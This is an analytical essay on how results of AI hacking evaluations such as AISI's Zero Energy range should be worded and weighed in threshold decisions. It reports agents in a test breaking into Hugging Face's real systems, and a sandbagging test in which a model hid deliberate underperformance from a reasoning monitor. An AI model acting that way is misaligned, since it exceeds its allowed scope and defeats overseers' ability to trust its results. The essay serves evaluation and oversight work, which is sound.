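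*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) divides its information in this way. Its public tables keep the counts but replace the types of weakness with anonymous labels to avoid revealing undisclosed flaws. The code, instructions, patches and logs of the agents' actions are available only under controlled access. Readers can reproduce the tables from the published data, but they can't independently rerun the experiment or check whether the underlying test worked as described.

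*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, lists cryptographic commitments as one way to support transparency when evaluators can't release everything. An evaluator could run the full configuration record through a hash function, which turns any document into a short code, and publish the code with the report. If the evaluator later released the record, anyone could recompute the code, and a match would show that nobody had altered the record in the meantime.

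The evaluator would need to add a long random string to the record first. Suppose the record gave only the modes of 20 controls in a standard format. With three possible modes for each control, there would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible records. A computer could quickly calculate the code for each and find the one that matched. A random string that stayed secret until the release would prevent this.

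A commitment can't show that the original record was true. If a router was misconfigured and the evaluators had not noticed, the code would preserve their mistake. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that trust in current evaluation reports depends on the developer being honest and complete, and that no vendor offers test results that outsiders can verify cryptographically. For now, a third party that inspects the range provides better evidence than one that only reads the annex.

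Publishing details after a delay eventually gives the public more information, but the details may come too late for some uses. A developer has to decide on safeguards before or soon after it releases a model, and a company choosing its defences may need the results within weeks. By the time a supplier has fixed a flaw, newer models may have replaced the one that found it. The details would still help researchers check the original claim and build better tests.

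A fix also doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it, and many networks are months behind on updates. If evaluators publish on the day a fix appears, attackers can use the details against organisations that are slow to update, though they can often work out the flaw from the fix itself. Waiting until nearly everyone has installed the fix could take years. A reasonable compromise is for evaluators to agree with the supplier on a set delay between the fix's release and publication.

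Publishing the full route through a range also makes the range much less useful for testing later models, and a replacement for one like Zero Energy could take months to build. Evaluators may therefore want to keep routes and passwords private until they retire a range, even if they release everything else.

Without a deadline, delayed release can easily become permanent secrecy. The European Commission's Code sets a deadline to protect outside researchers who study models already on the market. A developer's disclosure procedure may not allow the developer to block or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. Evaluators could set a similar default for configuration details, counted from the date of the fix.

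Adding the details later can be simple. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. Nineteen days later, it corrected the values for HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because of a misconfiguration, and recorded the correction in the card's change log. A similar entry could name a firewall or database once its supplier had fixed the flaw. If the flaw is still unfixed at the deadline, the entry can give the reason for the delay and a new review date.

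## How should a result be worded so that it claims only what was tested?

Most people who hear about an AI hacking test never see the configuration record, even if the evaluators publish one. They see a sentence or two in a summary, a news story or a headline. A scoped claim is a capability statement that names the conditions under which the evaluators got the result. A complete one has seven parts:

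- the model and version, and whether its safeguards were on
- the starting position
- the target, with its main controls and their modes
- the objective the model reached
- the number of successes and attempts
- the budget, in time, tokens or money
- what the test did not cover

For Zero Energy, a claim with all seven takes fewer than 80 words:

> In all 12 runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off obtained the main administrator's password hash in the research domain of one simulated company. It started with a route to internal systems but no passwords. Endpoint protection was on, Credential Guard was off and nobody was responding to alerts. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test did not cover getting in from outside or avoiding a security team.

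The version tested matters because developers may dispute a result over it. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests. As reported, the reply concerns only the model's safeguards, not its skill or the defences missing from the network.

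A result should state the agent's computing budget, because a model that failed may have run out of tokens. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured ability, and even how fast the best models appear to be improving.

### The wording of official statements

AISI wrote in April that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of autonomously attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. In September, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra could, "with the right tools and access", find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems".

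| Part | AISI on Mythos Preview | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Not given | Not given |
| Starting position | Access to the network already gained | "The right tools and access" |
| Target | Small, weakly defended, vulnerable company systems | "Many well-protected systems" |
| Objective | "Attacking" | Finding flaws and developing ways to exploit them |
| Success count | "One cyber range", with no count of runs | "Many", with no count |
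| Budget | Not given | Not given |
| Not tested | Well-defended systems, in the sentences that follow | Not given |

AISI's sentence is the better scoped of the two because it specifies what kind of network the model attacked and that the model started inside it. Its weakest word is "attacking", which doesn't show whether the attack worked. Elsewhere in the same post, AISI reported that the model completed the attack in three of ten runs. AISI also noted that it had explicitly directed the model to attack, so the result is no evidence of what the model would do without that instruction.

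"Weakly defended" is also a little too broad, since companies can be weak in different ways. A firm with passkeys on every account and nobody reading its alerts is weakly defended in one sense, but the test gives little indication of how well the model would do against it.

AISI wrote that it could not "say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. This wording matches the evidence, which did not settle the question either way.

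OpenAI's phrase is harder to defend. Many readers will take "well-protected systems" to mean companies with good security, but the expert-led tests described in the same announcement were against a browser and an operating system. In the browser test, Astra ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a file. In the operating system test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. A real attacker would first have to get someone to open the file in the first case, or get an account on the machine in the second. "The right tools and access" covers both conditions but doesn't name either.

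OpenAI also relied on public and private benchmarks, so it may have had more than these two examples in mind when it wrote "many". The phrase also paraphrases its own Critical threshold, which refers to "hardened" systems. But Irregular reported no successful attacks by the same model on "fully hardened" targets, and the two organisations may not mean the same thing by "hardened". OpenAI could have avoided the problem by naming the kinds of target:

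> In expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. These tests did not include a company network.

The NCSC's response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), was more careful. Peter Haigh wrote in it, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, that the results are not "proof" that AI can reliably compromise "any hardened organization" and do not "provide evidence" that a model could evade a capable security team.

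Haigh correctly distinguished "not proof" from "no evidence". Zero Energy had several strong controls, so the models' success there is some evidence that they can succeed against hardened networks, though well short of proof. Nobody was watching the network, so the test produced no evidence about whether the models could evade a security team.

The word "any" could still lead a hurried reader to think Haigh meant that hardened organisations are safe, so "every" would have been clearer. He denied only that the test proves AI can reliably break into all of them, which leaves open that AI can break into some.

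Infosecurity Magazine quotes AISI's December summary as concluding that the latest models can "autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path". This could refer to the one network AISI built or to networks of that kind in general. The past tense removes the ambiguity, because "compromised a simulated network in 12 of 12 runs" describes only what happened.

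### From report to headline

The Zero Energy result gradually lost its conditions as the story spread. AISI said the network had "stronger security controls" than its earlier range, but Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) begins with the model breaking into a "heavily protected" simulated corporate network. This turns AISI's comparison with an easier range into a claim about the network's absolute strength.

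UA.News' *OpenAI AI passed UK corporate network breach test* retells a report from the Turkish news agency Anadolu that closely matches the Anews article. The table compares the two articles and their headlines on six conditions.

| Condition | Anews article | UA.News article | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | First sentence | First sentence | Both mention only a "test" |
| 12 of 12 runs | Given | Given | Left out |
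| Safeguards off | Towards the end | Towards the end | Left out |
| No active defenders | Towards the end | Towards the end | Left out |
| Router error | "Configuration weakness" that eased access | Much the same | Left out |
| Median time of 15.4 hours | Left out, with only the fastest time given | Left out, with only the fastest time given | Anews rounds the fastest time to five hours |

Both articles kept more of the conditions than their headlines suggest. The description of the router error is the least accurate, because "configuration weakness" sounds like a flaw that the model found in the company's defences. Readers would not learn that the evaluators had made a mistake that let the models skip the network's edge. UA.News writes that the model "gained access to" the network, but the test failed to measure that step.

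Other outlets left out different conditions. Engadget gives the median time and cost and mentions the missing guardrails, but it omits that the model started inside the network and that there were no defenders. It also writes that the model "broke in on the first try". In April, The Decoder's headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, kept AISI's "weakly defended" but left out that the network was simulated and that seven of ten runs did not complete the attack. "End-to-end" is also misleading, since the model finished the attack but started with access to the network. The article itself explains most of this.

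Journalists were not the only ones to leave out conditions. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the models "blew through" AISI's defences the first time it tested them, and Constantin (2026) repeated his phrase in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A social media post by the head of an institute reaches more people than a technical report, so it needs the main conditions too.

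Publishing a record time also makes a misleading headline more likely. The fastest time in 12 runs depends partly on the number of runs, and another hundred would probably have produced a faster one. If evaluators put the median first and leave the record for the technical report, journalists are more likely to use the typical figure.

### What a success count can show

A success rate from a few runs is uncertain even for the network that the evaluators tested. The Wilson method, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives a reasonable range. Suppose the model's true success rate on the network is *p*, and a share *s* of *n* independent runs succeed. The 95% interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed share is not too surprising:

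|*s* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The square root is the typical amount by which chance moves the observed share *s* away from the true rate *p*. For 12 successes in 12 runs, *s* is 1. Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − *p* gives 1 − *p* ≤ 0.32*p*, so *p* is at least about 0.76. A simpler method, which puts *s* in place of *p* under the square root, would give 100% with no uncertainty, which can't be right after only 12 runs.

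| Result | 95% interval for the true rate on that network |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10, Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in April | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10, its newer checkpoint | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12, GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 76% to 100% |

Reporting April's result as "a 30% success rate" suggests far more precision than ten runs can provide. "Three of ten runs" is shorter and shows how small the sample was.

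The intervals apply only to repeated runs on one network. Suppose a model always beat half of all hardened companies and never beat the other half. Twelve runs against a company in the first half would give an interval of 76% to 100%, and twelve against one in the second half would give 0% to 24%. Neither interval would contain 50%, the share of companies the model could beat.

Zero Energy is therefore a sample of one for estimating how many companies a model could break into. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) obscures this by calling the 12 runs "tests", as if the model had beaten 12 different challenges. The wording "12 runs on one network" prevents that confusion. Twelve successes would have been good evidence about companies in general if AISI had run the model once on each of 12 networks chosen at random from real companies' designs.

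### Floors, ceilings and untested defences

Readers can also make the opposite error of concluding that whatever the evaluators did not test is safe. AISI warned against this in December, writing that its findings were conservative and "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

A success sets a floor on a model's ability, because the model has shown it can do the task, and more computing, better tools or a human guide could only add to what it can do. A failure doesn't set a ceiling, because the next attempt might have all three. If AISI had written in April that Mythos Preview "cannot attack industrial networks" because it had failed to complete Cooling Tower, the statement would have been out of date by May, when AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had succeeded.

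Failures by older models need especially careful wording. In AISI's April comparison on The Last Ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could use at most 10 million tokens per run, a tenth of Mythos Preview's limit. The comparison doesn't show that they would also have failed with the higher limit, though they probably would have.

However, a floor applies only to the task the model did. GPT-6.2 Astra can do at least what it did in Zero Energy, which was to get from internal access to an administrator's hash while nobody was responding. That isn't a floor for breaking into a company from outside, or for succeeding while a security team responds. "Conservative estimate" may also mislead readers into thinking AISI was being cautious about the danger to real companies, when it was describing the models' abilities. A clearer wording would be "a floor for what these models can do from this starting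 position against this network".

Whether a control was on and what the model did about it lead to four different statements.

| What happened in the test | Fair wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The control was on and the model got past it | "Got past the firewall in 6 of 10 runs" | "Firewalls don't stop this model" |
| The control was on and stopped the model | "Failed to get past the firewall in ten runs of 20 hours each" | "Cannot get past firewalls" |
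| The control was on, but not on the model's route | "Reached the objective without meeting the firewall" | "Got past the firewall" |
| The control was off | "Not tested against a firewall" | "Only works where there is no firewall" |

Most of the missing defences in Zero Energy belong in the last row. The test can't show whether Credential Guard or a security team would have stopped the models.

The missing defences also matter less for companies that don't have them, and Haigh noted that many live networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. Help Net Security explains that his warning about UK company networks took into account the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. Because the warning draws on more than the test, a report that repeats it should present it as the NCSC's judgement, not as a finding of the test.

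### Three claims rewritten

The claims below are invented. The first is about Harrow Freight, the fictional company from the earlier record, with the added assumptions that the model's safeguards were off and that its objective was to copy the customer database.

| Overbroad claim | Scoped claim |
|---|---|
| "The model can break into companies that use MFA." | "With its safeguards off, the model copied the customer database of one simulated company in 4 of 10 runs of up to 20 hours, starting outside with no passwords. Staff logins required MFA, but three of the four successes used a weak password that the designers had planted on an account without MFA." |
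| "AI guesses employees' passwords in minutes." | "With its safeguards off, the model guessed the passwords of 3 of 50 accounts in a single ten-minute run on a simulated login page. The page had no rate limit, lockout or MFA, and the test did not measure how the model would do with any of them on." |
| "Companies with a security team are safe from this model." | "With its safeguards off and 100 million tokens per run, the model failed to take over one simulated company in all ten runs. It started inside with an employee's password, and two analysts answered alerts day and night. The test did not cover smaller or slower teams." |

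The overbroad claim in the first example is misleading even though MFA was on, because most of the successful runs used an account that MFA didn't cover. The scoped claim also leaves out some of the record, such as the analyst who worked only the first eight hours and the firewall that failed to block attacks in run 4. A one-paragraph claim can't include everything, so it should link to the record. With four successes in ten runs, the true success rate on that network could be from about 17% to 69%.

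The second claim would alarm companies whose login pages have all three controls. The third would reassure companies that have no one on duty at night, although the test provides no evidence about them. Even for the network tested, ten failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 28%.

### Caveats that reassure too much

Scoped wording can lead readers to dismiss a result. A reader who learns that the network had no defenders, that Credential Guard was off and that the router was faulty may decide that the whole result was artificial. Help Net Security's summary of AISI's caveats shows how this could happen. Most of the caveats it lists made the models' task easier or their success look greater. The reasons to expect even better performance come afterwards in one short paragraph, so a reader who only counted the caveats would think the danger was exaggerated.

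Leaving the caveats out would only replace this error with the opposite one. A better answer is to put both limits in the same sentence, so that nobody can quote one without the other:

> Nobody was defending the network, so the result is no evidence of whether the model would beat a security team.

On its own, this kind of sentence can seem like a refusal to reach any conclusion, so evaluators should also say which organisations the result applies to. For Zero Energy, they could write that the result matters most to companies where an intruder already inside the network could work for 15 hours without anyone responding. That is a real warning to many companies, and it doesn't require guessing how the model would do against a security team.

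Where a report states the limits of a test also matters. Anews says that there were no defenders only towards the end of its article, after the reader has formed the impression that a model defeated a strong defence. Mathur does better by opening with the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it.

Even a headline has room for the most important condition. The EconoTimes headline is 13 words long and omits that nobody was defending the network. "GPT-6.2 Astra hacks simulated company with no defenders in all 12 runs" includes that condition and is one word shorter. The article's first sentence could then add that the model's safeguards were off and that it started with access to internal systems.

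## How should a threshold decision treat controls that were missing from the test?

A published claim can leave open whether a model would have got past a control that was off, but a developer making a threshold decision has to either apply stronger safeguards or carry on without them. How much a missing control should count depends on what the threshold requires of the target and on which mistake the developer would rather make.

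### What OpenAI's thresholds require of the target

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Each level has two conditions, and a model reaches that level by meeting either one.

| Level | What the model can do | How OpenAI describes the target |
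|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations | "Reasonably hardened targets" |
| High | Automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws | Flaws need only be "operationally relevant" |
| Critical | Find zero-day flaws of all severity levels and build working exploits, with no human help | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Critical | Devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish, given only a broad goal | "Hardened targets" |

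A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. In the rest of this section, "the exploit condition" and "the attack condition" refer to the two Critical conditions.

Three of the four conditions require a hardened target, but none specifies which controls make a target hardened or how "reasonably hardened" differs from "hardened". Two reviewers could agree about every control on AISI's Zero Energy network and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

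In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI describes a High model as one that can attack "well-defended systems" remotely through zero-days, or help substantially with "complex, stealthy" intrusions. A test without monitoring can't show whether an intrusion is stealthy, because nothing on the network is set up to detect it.

A threshold can also depend on how much a model helps human attackers. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching a threshold of this kind. The target's defences still matter here, because help that works only against undefended systems is much less useful to an attacker.

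OpenAI's thresholds are about severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI considered three scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. A missing control matters most if the targets in a scenario would have it. A large bank probably has people answering alerts at night, so a test without them is weaker evidence about the financial scenario. Their absence matters less for the spreading exploit, which could do enormous damage among organisations that have no such team.

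### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. The evidence was expert opinion and a few days of internal tests.

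Because of that uncertainty, OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It also planned for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that by 18 August the company had moved from being unable to rule out the Critical level to having "preliminary evidence" for it. That month's precautions were also a response to an incident in which OpenAI agents taking the *ExploitGym* test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's.

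On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model and its system card two days later.

The most important evidence came from tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. It received a goal, the target's source code and builds, and ordinary research tools. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but could not contribute ideas or steer the research.

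In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and combine them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the build they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the version that users get. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened system.

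The browser test is a rare published case in which a developer found that protections had been missing and repeated the test with them on. Without the repeat, OpenAI would have had only a 29-hour result against a weakened browser and could not have known what it meant for a normal one.

The 12 hours do not measure how much the missing protections slow an attacker, because Astra already knew the flaws and had a working exploit, and the two builds may have differed in other ways. The total of 41 hours is a better guide to the whole attack, although a fresh attempt on the official release might have taken more or less time. The result also depended on how long OpenAI let the second attempt run, since the protections would have appeared to hold if OpenAI had stopped it after an hour.

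OpenAI's announcement on 1 September didn't mention the weaker build. The system card mentioned it but didn't name the browser or the missing protections, because the flaws might still be unpatched.

### Which condition the evidence supports

| Evidence | Exploit condition | Attack condition |
|---|---|---|
| Browser test, official release | Strong, for one system | Little, since the target was a single program |
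| Operating system test | Strong, for one system | Little, for the same reason |
| *ExploitBench* and OpenAI's newer version of it | Indirect: the tasks use known flaws, though Astra also found and used two zero-days | None |
| Irregular's tests of real products | Mixed: several zero-days, but no success on "fully hardened" targets | Little |
| Irregular's network scenarios | None | Some: whole attacks, but on networks with deliberate weaknesses |
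| Zero Energy, published in December | Little | Considerable, but the models started inside and nobody responded to alerts |

In September, the case for Critical therefore rested mainly on the exploit condition. The evidence is weakest on whether Astra could exploit "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes successes against two and writes that its targets "included" these, but does not give the number of targets or attempts. Irregular's zero-days increase the number of real systems that Astra could attack, but it is unclear whether those systems were hardened. In Irregular's browser attack, for instance, the content sandbox was off.

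OpenAI did not explain why its tests outweighed Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets. Perhaps Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than OpenAI's, or Astra had less time and fewer helper agents there. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't negate the two successes, but they are a reason to doubt that it would succeed against most hardened systems.

One could also object that the requirement that no human intervene was not met, because OpenAI's experts noticed that the browser build was wrong and set a new goal. This seems a minor departure, since a criminal could give the same instruction and, by OpenAI's account, the experts supplied no technical ideas.

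Zero Energy came three months too late to influence the decision, but it supplied some of the evidence missing for the attack condition. The models received only an objective and devised new techniques against a network with several strong controls. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI sees this behaviour as support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models. However, the attack was incomplete because the router error let the models skip the perimeter.

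Which missing controls matter depends on the condition being assessed. MFA, firewalls between zones and a security team have almost no bearing on whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a browser. The lack of defenders in Zero Energy therefore raises a fair doubt about the attack condition, but it would not overturn the September decision. A missing browser sandbox would be a much more serious objection to that decision.

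OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but the September announcement used essentially the 2025 definition. A rewrite could settle much of the argument about "hardened" by listing the controls a target must have for each condition.

### Counting only defended tests

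The strictest way to handle missing controls is to ignore any result obtained without them. This follows the wording of the threshold closely, since success against an undefended network doesn't show that a model can attack a hardened one. It also avoids false alarms, which are disruptive. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate work, and OpenAI expected the safeguards on Astra to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people defending networks.

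Under this rule, a developer could miss a dangerous model because nobody had built the right test. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over The Last Ones, one of AISI's undefended ranges, but the rule would have given that result no weight.

The rule also gives developers a reason to avoid defended tests, because a company that never ran one would never have to declare that its model had crossed the threshold. Nor does the rule settle the problem of definition, since someone still has to decide whether a network like Zero Energy, with endpoint protection but no security team, counts as defended.

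### Assuming that missing controls would fail

A developer can instead treat an undefended success as if the missing control had been on and the model had got past it. This is quick and needs no new test. It makes most sense when failing to notice a dangerous model would be far worse than applying safeguards too early. If it would be 19 times as bad, for example, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever it thinks the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 5%, because at 5% the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). Being unable to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold can therefore be a good enough reason to act.

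OpenAI already uses a similar rule for biology. Astra refused some questions in its tests of dangerous biological knowledge, which could hide what it knew, so OpenAI also calculated each score with the refusals counted as successes. On one set of 60 questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past OpenAI's 80% warning level. With the adjustment, Astra passed the warning level on three of four tests instead of two, and as a precaution OpenAI treated the model as High.

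The comparison with hacking tests is imperfect because a refusal may hide knowledge the model has, while a control missing from the test is an obstacle outside the model. Such obstacles often worked in the paired experiments.

If applied even to tests with no defences, the assumption would make almost any capable model Critical. Claude Code solved RAND's undefended tasks for less than $20, but that doesn't show it could break into a well-guarded bank. If every new model is Critical, a developer can no longer use the label to decide where its strictest safeguards are needed. The assumption is easier to justify when the test network lacked one or two controls than when it had none.

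### Applying an estimated discount

A discount lies between these extremes. Let *u* be the model's success rate without a control, and *g* the chance that an attack which would have succeeded without it also gets past it. The success rate with the control on is then:

*d* = *u* × *g*

AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so we can take *u* as 0.3. If we know nothing about *g*, *d* could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. If we count only defended tests, we treat this whole range as no evidence, while assuming that controls fail means setting *d* to 0.3.

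Suppose experts judge that *g* is between 0.4 and 0.8. That narrows *d* to between 0.12 and 0.24. But *u* is also uncertain, because with only ten runs the true rate could be from about 0.11 to 0.60. Combining the two ranges puts *d* anywhere from 0.04 to 0.48.

Even at the lower success rate of 0.12, a persistent attacker would probably succeed. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.88²⁰, or about 0.08, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.92. To keep that chance below 10%, the control would have to stop more than 98% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A discount that halves the success rate may therefore make no difference to the threshold decision.

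This approach is useful because the developer must state its assumed value of *g*, which critics can then replace with their own. It also shows when they don't need to agree on a value, because the model would cross the threshold at every plausible one.

Bayesian networks extend the idea to a whole attack, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes them for threshold decisions. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events, such as getting a password, passing MFA, triggering an alert and reaching the objective. Each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. The analyst uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities when new evidence arrives.

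Suppose experts are evenly divided between thinking that *g* is 0.2 and thinking it is 0.8. The average is 0.5, which makes *d* 0.15. Evaluators then run three trials that start just in front of the control, and the model gets past it in two. That result has a probability of 0.384 if *g* is 0.8 but only 0.096 if *g* is 0.2, so the higher value is now four times as likely as the lower one. The average rises to 0.68 and *d* to about 0.20.

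Three trials changed the estimate considerably. Without them, the network's output would only have been the experts' guesses in a more impressive form. This is the main drawback of any discount. The paired experiments gave such different results that a developer that wanted to avoid the threshold could find one to support almost any number.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Detection can make repeated attempts much less dangerous. Suppose *d* is 0.12 and each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting a team that shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of getting in within 20 attempts falls from 92% to about 21%. Detection helps this much only if all 20 attempts are against the same company. An attacker who tries 20 companies once each loses little when one of them notices, unless that company warns the others.

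A fast attacker may not need to hide. In a passage quoted by Mathur, AISI writes that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" a security team. A single value of *g* for "monitoring" combines avoiding and outpacing, although faster models would help only with outpacing.

The multiplication also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose a control is badly configured at 40% of companies, where it never stops the model, and works perfectly at the rest. The average *g* is still 0.4, but the probability that at least one of 20 attempts against a single company succeeds is now only 0.40, because at most companies every attempt fails. Twenty attempts at 20 unrelated companies would still give 0.92. If all 20 companies use the same product, so that they either all have the flaw or all lack it, the probability is 0.40 again. But if the product is flawed, the attacker would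 probably get into several companies at once, so the chance of a disaster can be higher even though the chance of any success is lower.

Controls can fail together as well, so multiplying a separate discount for every missing control can make a network look far safer than it is. If a model has a 40% chance of getting past each of two controls, multiplying gives a 16% chance of getting past both. But an attacker who steals an administrator's account might be able to switch both off, and the true chance could then be close to 40%.

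Finally, a security product can have flaws of its own. VPNs and firewalls are programs that attackers can often reach from the internet, and the monitoring system in Alias Robotics' test exposed new passwords to the attacker. Let *v* be the chance that the model gets in through a flaw in the control when its ordinary attack fails. The success rate becomes:

*d* = *u* × *g* + (1 − *u* × *g*) × *v*

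If *u* × *g* is 0.12 and *v* is 0.1, *d* is about 0.21. If *v* is instead above about 0.2, *d* exceeds the original 0.3, which means the control has made the network easier to attack. So assuming that missing controls fail is not always the worst case.

### Testing again with the control on

With a new test, evaluators can measure *g* instead of guessing it. In OpenAI's browser test, this took 12 more hours and turned a doubtful result into strong evidence. AISI plans to start Zero Energy from outside the perimeter, which would let it measure the perimeter's effect too.

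Computing is often the smaller part of the cost. If evaluators test five controls, first with all of them on and then with each switched off in turn, running the model ten times in each arrangement takes 60 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, that would cost about $10,000. Testing every combination would take 320 runs and cost about $54,000. But AISI took five months to build the network, and a security team that responds around the clock has to work in shifts. Some controls, such as Credential Guard, are also difficult to run on a simulated network.

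A repeat is most convincing when the model succeeds, because failure is harder to interpret. A model with a true success rate of 12% has a 28% chance of failing ten runs in a row. A model may also fail because it ran out of time, as when a browser attack is stopped after the first hour.

The model might even fail on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases. This doesn't show that Astra would fail on purpose unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. A developer that uses a failed test to conclude that a model is below a threshold should therefore check the logs for signs that the model tried.

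### Combining the rules

Testing again gives the best answer, but the developer needs a policy for the weeks or months until the results arrive. The sensible default is to assume provisionally that the missing controls would fail, apply the corresponding safeguards, and set a date for the new test. OpenAI did something close to this with Astra. It took precautions in August, while the evidence was incomplete, and made a formal decision in September.

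OpenAI's framework allows a decision to take missing controls into account, because it calls for "holistic judgment", including of how reliable the test methods were. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence, can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision.

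Discounts are most useful for choosing what to test. If the decision would be the same whether *g* was 0.1 or 0.9, repeating the test with the missing control on can wait. Run logs can narrow the range for *g* with little work, because a control that no successful run would have encountered couldn't have changed those runs. Counting only defended tests is still the right rule for telling the public that a model has beaten a particular defence.

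The provisional assumption is hard to justify for a test with no defences at all, where the developer would do better to treat the model's success as a reason to run a harder test. The assumption also needs an end date. Otherwise a developer could keep useful capabilities from defenders indefinitely because of results from one poorly equipped range.

### What the written decision should record

A developer should record which condition of the threshold it relied on, because the condition determines which missing controls matter. For each of those controls, the developer should also record the assumed effect, the evidence for it, and what result would change the decision. The table shows how a developer might do this if it used Zero Energy as evidence for the attack condition.

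| Missing from the test | Assumed effect | Evidence | What would change the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Would stop some runs | The router error let the models skip it, so there is no measurement | Results from AISI's planned outside start |
| Security team | Provisionally none; the true effect could be large | Median run of 15.4 hours, with nobody responding | Repeated failures against a staffed team, with no sign that the model ran out of time or held back |
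| Credential Guard | Small if the models took the hash from a domain controller, possibly large if they took it from memory | Logs of the successful runs | A repeat on machines that can run it |
| Cloud identity provider | Unknown, and could help or hinder the model | None | A test on a network that has one |

The record should also show whether the decision is provisional, which safeguards apply in the meantime, who made the decision and when they will review it. Reviewers who disagreed should be able to add their reasons. For Astra, OpenAI could have used such a record to explain why it gave its own browser and operating system tests more weight than Irregular's failures.

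A decision that a model is below the threshold is usually much easier to overturn than one that the model has reached it, because a success demonstrates ability but a failure doesn't rule it out. Later failures elsewhere would not overturn the Astra decision, but discovering a problem with the tests themselves could, such as that the official browser release was also running without an important protection, or that the experts had given the model a crucial idea.

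OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would take the form of safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation. A developer could include the table above in such a document with little extra work. The public version could leave out product names and unpatched flaws, but it should keep the assumed effects, since outsiders are most likely to dispute them.
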